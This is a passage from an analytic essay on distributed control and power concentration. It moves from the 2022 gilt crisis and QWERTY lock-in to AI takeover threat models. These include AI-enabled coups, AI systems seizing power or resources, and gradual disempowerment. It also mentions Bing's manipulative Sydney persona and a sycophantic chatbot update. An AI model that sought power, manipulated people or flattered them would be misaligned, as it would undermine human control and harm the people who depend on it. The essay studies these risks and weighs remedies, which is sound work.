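Just three firms made 70% of the LDI sector's gilt sales at the height of the crisis, according to Central Banking's *BoE paper explores 'anatomy' of gilts crisis*, which reports on Pinter's *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (2023). Prices might have fallen noticeably less without one of the three, so the selling does poorly on the removal test for distributed control. The firms were following rules about debt that they or their lenders had set in advance. They were losing money on the gilts they still held, and nothing suggests that they wanted to defeat the budget. They therefore fail Abizadeh's welcome test, although their sales had a very large effect.

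The pension schemes behind the funds had enough money to prevent most of the sales. Together with the LDI funds, they owned £1,581 billion of financial assets at the end of August, and the funds' debts never exceeded 15–20% of the combined balance sheet. Higher yields had also improved the schemes' finances by making future pensions cost less to cover. But moving money into an LDI fund could require formal approval from a scheme's trustees, which took longer than the funds could wait. Some funds also pooled money from more than 20 schemes, and each scheme could wait for the others to pay. Pooled funds sold about 13 percentage points more of their gilts than funds with a single investor. Dowding's explanation of powerlessness fits these schemes well, since they had enough money to stop the fall but could not act together in time.

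Hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds that often bet on falling prices, were in a better position to help. They held positions on about £200 billion of gilts and related contracts that gained value as gilt prices fell, so they had profited from the crisis. They bought some gilts on 26 and 27 September, then £3.76 billion on the morning of the 28th, before the Bank's announcement. This was 44% of their purchases in the two weeks after the mini-budget, and five funds accounted for two thirds of it. Anyone who bought long-dated gilts that morning and sold them at the end of the day would have made about 40%.

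Pinter and colleagues suspect that hedge funds were waiting for the Bank to step in, but they call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive, since the funds may instead have feared that prices would fall further. Either way, the hedge funds profited from a fall that other investors had set off. Lukes would blame them for the delay only if they could have stopped the fall and had some responsibility to do so.

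The Bank of England had the clearest power of anyone involved. It moved the 30-year yield by more than a percentage point with one announcement, and it chose which gilts to buy and when to stop. The Bank's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* gives the purpose of the purchases as protecting financial stability. The 14 October deadline gave pension schemes a reason to find money quickly and meant the government could not count on the Bank's purchases for long.

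Two feedback loops operated during the crisis. In the first, falling prices forced sales, which pushed prices down further. In the second, rising borrowing costs put pressure on the government to withdraw its tax cuts, and it did. No investor directed this correction. But it was partly a reaction to the first loop, so the government was responding to a weakness in how pension funds had borrowed as well as to investors' opinion of its budget. A bad inflation report could have triggered the same forced sales.

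Nobody can tell whether the government would have backed down if bond prices had fallen half as far. Truss was also losing support among voters and her own MPs, and the price comparisons cannot separate these pressures from the effect of the bond market.

### Whether QWERTY is locked in

Typists have used the QWERTY keyboard for about 150 years. The economist Paul David argued in 1985 that it lasted more because of historical accident than because of its quality. Christopher Latham Sholes developed the layout for an early typewriter whose moving parts tended to jam, and the manufacturer Remington began to sell it in the 1870s. As more typists learned the layout, more offices bought machines to suit them, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but few offices had machines that used it. David cited US Navy tests in which typists who switched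 to Dvorak's layout soon repaid the cost of their retraining.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, replied in 1990 that Dvorak's layout was probably little or no better than QWERTY. They criticised the design of the Navy tests and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in them. A later test for the US government found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that if Dvorak's layout had been much faster, large employers could have trained their own typists on it and kept the gains.

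Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about the layout's quality, because David's case for a costly mistake depended heavily on the Navy tests. But a control loop could still be what keeps a good layout in use, and the correction test would reveal it. A medieval street plan may last for centuries because nobody wants to pay to move the buildings, but it has only persisted, since nothing restores the old route if a city reroutes one street. In David's account, offices and typists would push a changed keyboard layout back to the standard one.

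Suppose that typing on QWERTY is worth 5 points to a typist and typing on a rival layout is worth 7. Being able to work in every office is worth another 10. If s is the share of offices that use the rival, the total values are:

QWERTY: 5 + 10 × (1 − s)

rival: 7 + 10 × s

The two values are equal when s is 0.4. If a manufacturer gets the rival into 30% of offices, QWERTY is worth 12 points and the rival 10. New typists learn QWERTY, offices buy machines to suit them, and the rival's share falls. If the manufacturer reaches 50%, the rival is worth 12 points and QWERTY 10, so typists start to choose the rival, and the same loop spreads it until it becomes the new standard. This kind of lock-in is distributed control only within limits, because the loop corrects small departures from the standard but amplifies large ones.

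The loop is probably much weaker now. Most computers let people change to Dvorak's layout in the settings, so a typist can use it in almost any office. With the 10 points gone from both sides, the rival in the example would win by 7 to 5, but in reality few people have switched. Perhaps the gain is too small to notice, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, or perhaps relearning to type takes more effort than it saves. Either reason would apply to each typist separately, without any feedback between typists and offices, so QWERTY's survival today looks more like persistence than control.

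### How often outcomes come about this way

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism exists, as the bond crisis did for forced selling. The crisis also makes it plausible that uncoordinated sellers can help to defeat a government, but it cannot show how often they do, since people study it because the government gave in. If 100 governments announced budgets that bond investors disliked and four backed down, someone who read only about those four would think that governments always back down. A fairer study would start with every budget that was followed by, say, a one-point rise in yields within a week, and count how many governments kept their plans.

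Standards have the same problem. QWERTY is famous because it survived, while theorists of lock-in give less attention to the many formats, such as the floppy disk, that better ones replaced. Governments also sometimes regulate despite investors' threats. After 2008, Britain made banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money, although banks had long warned that they would respond by lending less, which is the kind of punishment Lindblom described.

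The selection also works in the other direction, because Lindblom's mechanism is most effective when a minister drops a reform before announcing it, which leaves no crisis to study. Cabinet papers and officials' private advice would be better evidence of this than public defeats. They would also record some mistaken fears, since a minister unaware of Przeworski and Wallerstein's result might abandon a tax that investors would have tolerated.

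## How distributed control relates to theories of power concentration

Power is concentrated when a few agents can decide outcomes for many others, with little check on them. Much of the writing about AI and concentrated power therefore concerns a person, group or machine that takes power. In the bond crisis of 2022, however, the British government lost control of its budget without any investor gaining control of it. Some writers describe how people could similarly lose their influence without anyone in particular gaining it.

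### Theories in which someone takes power

One worry is that a small group could use AI to seize a state. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a coup is difficult today. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff the police, the army and the intelligence services. These people can refuse orders, or stand aside while someone else overthrows the ruler, so the ruler cannot treat them or their families too badly. AI systems that did the same work would have no relatives among the people they were ordered to suppress. If the ruler managed to control them, they also would not refuse orders on grounds of conscience or build a following of their own.

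Replacing people with AI systems could also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose each plotter has a 10% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot that needs 20 people has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of staying secret. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance is about 73%. Real plotters choose people they trust, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect. The plotters would also need highly steerable AI systems that few other people can steer.

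Another worry is that AI systems would seek power for themselves because it helps with nearly any goal. Bales points out that this doesn't yet show that humans would lose power. The argument is about power-to, the ability to bring about outcomes, and one party can gain this without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and her patients can also do more than before.

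Bales considers two ways to fill this gap. In the first, AI systems take power over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. This requires a middle range of ability, because weak systems could not overpower people, and extremely capable ones would gain little from human work and human anger would pose little threat to them. Even within that range, trade might serve the systems better than force, since wars are destructive and the stronger side can lose.

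In the second, AI systems take resources that people need. This could happen even if people were neither useful nor dangerous to them, but it is much more likely if the systems have what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals. A program that tries to make as much money as possible, by any method and for as long as it can, can always use more resources, while one that has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute needs very few. Bales thinks it is an open question whether future systems will have such goals, but he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably.

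### Losing power when nobody gains it

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment: domination by someone with illegitimate power; disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer decides the direction of civilisation; and incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build a good life, for example because they cannot get food and shelter.

His definition of disenfranchisement concerns humanity as a species, so a human dictator who decided everything would not disenfranchise humanity, because a human would still be deciding. A coup could therefore produce the most extreme concentration of power without any disenfranchisement in this sense. The table compares this case with the other possibilities.

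| | Coup by a few people | Takeover by AI systems | Drift that nobody directs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Yes | Likely, if the systems have a use for power over people | No |
| Incapacitation | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Disenfranchisement | No, if the rulers really decide | Likely, if the systems' goals are broad enough | Possible |

Drift alone can cause incapacitation but not domination, which needs a dominator. If 1,000 companies each ran a data centre that used 0.08% of a region's water, together they would use 80% of it, and the region's farmers could go out of business without any company having power over them. Bales compares this kind of harm to a plague of locusts, in which each insect eats very little.

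He makes a similar point about disenfranchisement in a footnote, where he allows that many AI systems with modest goals might together deprive humans of their influence without aiming to. He does not pursue the idea, because working out how so many systems would interact would require a separate paper.

Chin and colleagues also think that disruption alone can make people lose control, without AI gaining it. If every shop in a town orders its stock through the same software, and that software stops working properly after a flood, the town loses control of its food supply, but it would be strange to say that the software has taken control.

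### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues develop the possibility that Bales sets aside. They call an economy, state or culture "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they make six claims:

1. These systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees that they will stay that way.
2. People keep them aligned partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
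3. If AI takes over much of that work and thought, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Misalignment can spread between systems, as when a company uses its money to change a law and the new law makes it richer.
6. If several systems drift far enough, people could become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

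None of these claims requires an AI system that seeks power. Each company can adopt AI simply to keep up with its competitors, as in Critch's Production Web.

The most distinctive claim in the argument is that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. Someone in a rich country can easily buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain by supplying it, and because she has earned the money by doing useful work for others. If AI did her job better and more cheaply, employers would no longer need her. Unless the government gave her an income, coffee sellers would have little reason to serve her either.

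States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped push states towards public education and wider political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which live largely on revenue from sources such as oil. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

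Suppose a government gets £80 of every £100 in revenue by taxing people's work. A strike that stops a quarter of this work costs the government £20. If AI companies later pay most of the tax and people's work brings in only £10, the same strike costs £2.50. Citizens may still have the vote, but the government has less to lose by ignoring them between elections or by making elections less fair.

Lindblom thought that governments give in to business because they need investment. Kulveit and colleagues similarly think that governments serve the public because they need its work. In both accounts, the side that needs the other less has more influence.

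The evidence from rentier states is suggestive but not conclusive. Norway has earned huge sums from oil and is still a democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Its example therefore does not show what would happen to a state that no longer needed its people. No such state has ever existed. Kulveit and colleagues say this is why people overlook how much a state's dependence on its people matters, but it also means nobody can test their claim directly.

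They distinguish relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may be better off than ever. If the economy grows tenfold while consumers' share of spending falls from 70% to 14%, people can buy twice as much as before, but the share of production that their choices determine falls by four-fifths.

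Handing work over to AI is not enough to make either outcome permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if humanity has lost both its influence and every realistic way of regaining it. People who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would fail.

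Kulveit and colleagues argue that repairing one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can buy things again, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. The government could also protect them from manipulative AI content, but only by gaining more control over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more power over the government to prevent abuse would make it more exposed to whatever an AI-driven culture had led them to want.

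### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, habits and values as cultural variants that compete to spread. Some variants, such as good recipes, spread because they help people. Others spread by exploiting people, like chain letters that warn of bad luck for anyone who fails to pass them on.

Until now, both kinds have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them, or to disappear when they lost to their rivals. This limited the harm a belief could do, though it still allowed a great deal of cruelty. If AI systems can also write, select and pass on ideas, a harmful idea could keep spreading even after it had destroyed its human followers. Ideas might also spread because they are easy for AI systems to reproduce, whether or not they are good for anyone.

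Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, though they accept that it did little harm. Users posted their conversations with Sydney, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting, and developers usually modify their products to prevent this. Sydney is weak evidence that ideas can spread without people, because it became famous through users who found it fascinating. People were still choosing what to pass on, as they were when podcasters took up "delve" and later dropped it.

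AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and propaganda bots. Kulveit and colleagues call these learned defences "antibodies" and worry that AI will produce convincing new forms of manipulation faster than people can learn to resist them.

They do not assume that human culture would wither. Many Indigenous artists in North America now have better tools and larger audiences than earlier generations had, but their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. Human culture could similarly flourish while most of what shapes society happens outside it.

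Culture shapes what people want, which complicates this part of the argument. If AI-made entertainment taught people to want only more of the same, culture would satisfy their wants perfectly and count as aligned. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that preferences depend on culture, but reply that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects human welfare. Their reply is reasonable, but it means satisfaction surveys could miss the problem. Bales notes a similar complication for disenfranchisement, since people whose preferences AI had shaped might still make all the decisions.

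### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He objects that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out the negative feedback from people who notice a change, dislike it and organise against it, so society appears to slide towards disaster almost unopposed.

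Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who were English textile workers that broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on the use of AI. He adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier generations. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

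He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. He therefore thinks several different paths are more likely than a single worldwide loss of influence.

Expectations about AI could matter as much as the technology. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks that fear of advanced AI could similarly provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect or halt its development before it arrives, a turning point he calls a "social singularity". Predictions of disempowerment could therefore prevent it by provoking such a reaction.

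Jedlička is right that the scenario needs a better account of resistance, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss it. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They also argue that competitors would displace anyone who held back, and that a state with advanced AI might detect and stop unrest before it became dangerous. But they don't explain when resistance would succeed, and the institutions they describe have often changed course under public pressure.

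Jedlička's examples show that people resist, but not that they win. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power for decades. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. In the tax example, workers who strike while their absence costs the government £20 have a much better chance than those who wait until it costs £2.50. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. Neither side estimates how fast people would organise or how fast they would lose their leverage.

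If some countries kept people in important roles and prospered, others could copy them. But if those countries fell behind economically or militarily, they would come under pressure to give up their protections.

### A single order without a single ruler

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

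The agency could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI system, but a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement would also qualify, even without a ruler. According to the EA Forum's entry on the concept, humanity as a whole would only have to behave roughly like a coherent agent.

A singleton made of norms would come close to distributed control. Suppose all countries agree never to build a certain weapon. They inspect one another, stop trading with any country that breaks the rule, and punish countries that keep trading with the offender. This arrangement would pass the removal test, because the others would continue if one country stopped inspecting, and the correction test, because they would correct any violation.

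Whether an order in which many countries enforce the same rule is a singleton depends on what else the countries can do together. If they can amend the rule when circumstances change, they are acting much like a single agent. If each enforces an inherited rule and there is no procedure for changing it, the order may last for centuries without the countries deciding anything together. Competition between automated companies is even less like a singleton. It persists because the companies cannot coordinate, whereas a singleton could solve coordination problems.

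Unified control and concentrated power can each exist without the other. A world democracy would be a singleton in which billions of people shared power. A world of 200 independent dictatorships would have no singleton, but power would be highly concentrated within each country. Gradual disempowerment could happen without either unified control or concentrated power. A binding global treaty might help prevent it by stopping countries from racing to replace people, but anyone who gained control of the treaty's enforcement would have enormous power.

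### Whether distributed control is a form of concentration

One answer is that distributed control cannot be concentrated power, because concentration requires a few agents who can decide, and under distributed control nobody can. Lukes would probably agree, since he ties power to responsibility. This answer avoids blaming people who could not have changed anything. But it is little comfort to citizens who have lost their say over public policy, because their loss is just as great even if nobody else has gained control.

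Another answer is that distributed control can count as concentrated power if the people it affects have no say in it. Hayward's democratic standard supports a version of this, since it judges power relations by how far people can help to reshape them. However, this answer stretches the word "concentration" too far. Nobody can vote on English spelling, and a single writer who tries to reform it will fail, but no person or group holds concentrated power over it. It is clearer to say that people lack influence and then ask separately whether someone else has it.

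It also matters which decisions people have lost control over. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. A driver who lets an app choose the route still chooses the destination. A loss of influence becomes serious when it reaches decisions that people care about and could not easily take back.

A third view is that distributed control becomes concentrated power once someone can steer the system. This is the most useful of the views, provided that it counts power as concentrated when a few people become able to do this, even if they never do, because power is a capacity. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt revealed that one person could alter what the chatbot told everyone, but that person had this ability before making the change.

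The third view also connects gradual disempowerment to coups, since a shift that nobody directed could make it easier for someone to seize power later. Suppose ten competing companies supply the AI systems that do most of a government's work. Citizens have lost much of their leverage, although no company can decide policy alone. If one company then buys the other nine, it gains power over a government that has already dismissed most of the officials who might have refused its instructions.

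### Measuring concentration at each layer

Regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. It ranges from close to zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 guidelines of the American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The ten equal apps from the earlier example, which share one supplier's model, look very different depending on which market the regulator examines:

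the apps: 10 × 10² = 1,000

the model supplier: 1 × 100² = 10,000

Now suppose six of the apps use one model and four use another, but both models run in a single company's data centres. The apps still score 1,000. The models score 60² + 40² = 5,200, and the data centres score 10,000.

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, gives reasons to examine the lower layers. Drawing on Strange, he argues that structural power comes from controlling finance, computing infrastructure, supply chains and technical standards, as well as models and data. He treats a technology as infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. Countries outside the frontier of AI development may therefore use AI widely while controlling little of what it depends on. Herrera's conceptual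 framework identifies where to look for concentration, but he does not measure it in any market.

Two layers with the same score can give their owners different kinds of power. The data-centre company in the example could raise its prices or cut off both models, which would be very disruptive, but it would find it much harder to change the models' political slant unnoticed. A model supplier could do this with a routine update. The index also doesn't measure how easily customers can leave.

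A high score can coexist with low steerability. Suppose each of the ten apps downloads its own copy of a freely available model. The model has a 100% share and exposes all users to the same biases, but its developer cannot change the copies, so power over future changes is spread among the ten companies. Conversely, ten companies with entirely different models could all let one contractor edit their prompts. The index would be 1,000, but the contractor could alter every answer. To find this kind of concentration, an investigator has to ask who can make changes, down to individual employees.

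### What different remedies would achieve

If a government split the only model supplier into two equal companies, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, and no single update would reach everyone. This would make it harder for a small group to steer the whole population. However, both companies would start with the same model, so its existing flaws would remain. They would also have to compete with each other, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that hand more decisions to AI. A break-up could therefore reduce the risk of a coup while increasing the pressure to replace people.

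Using a greater variety of models would reduce the shared flaws that a break-up leaves in place. If employers screened applicants with models that made different mistakes, a good candidate whom one model wrongly rejected would have a better chance elsewhere. But different models can still push people in the same direction if their developers all train them on clicks or thumbs-up ratings. Variety would also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because ten different models can replace an office's staff as completely as one can.

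Companies could also limit who may alter a system, for example by requiring two people to approve every change and letting outsiders inspect the records. These limits would address cases like Grok's, in which one person bypassed the usual review, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, which the company itself decided to release. An internal rule also would not restrain leaders who agreed among themselves to slant a model, so someone outside the company would need the power to detect or block the change.

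Such limits can make mistakes slower to fix. Making a system impossible to alter would prevent anyone from capturing it, but also from correcting it. A long approval process might have left OpenAI's flattering chatbot uncorrected for several more days. A company could reduce the delay by letting staff restore an earlier approved version at any time while requiring more approval for new ones.

Of these remedies, only preserving human participation directly addresses gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing revenue from AI to subsidise human work. They also propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. To find out whether people are losing influence, they would track AI's share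 of GDP, how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI, and how complicated new laws become. Human participation would also help protect against coups, because soldiers and officials could still refuse unlawful orders.

These measures could be expensive. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that applied it alone might lose ground to countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

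Participation also has to give people leverage. An official who must approve 400 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If she almost never refuses, the government would lose little by replacing her. A subsidised job that nobody needs has the same weakness, since it provides only an income. If institutions serve people because they depend on their participation, the roles most worth protecting are those in which a refusal would stop something important, such as those of soldiers, judges and tax inspectors.
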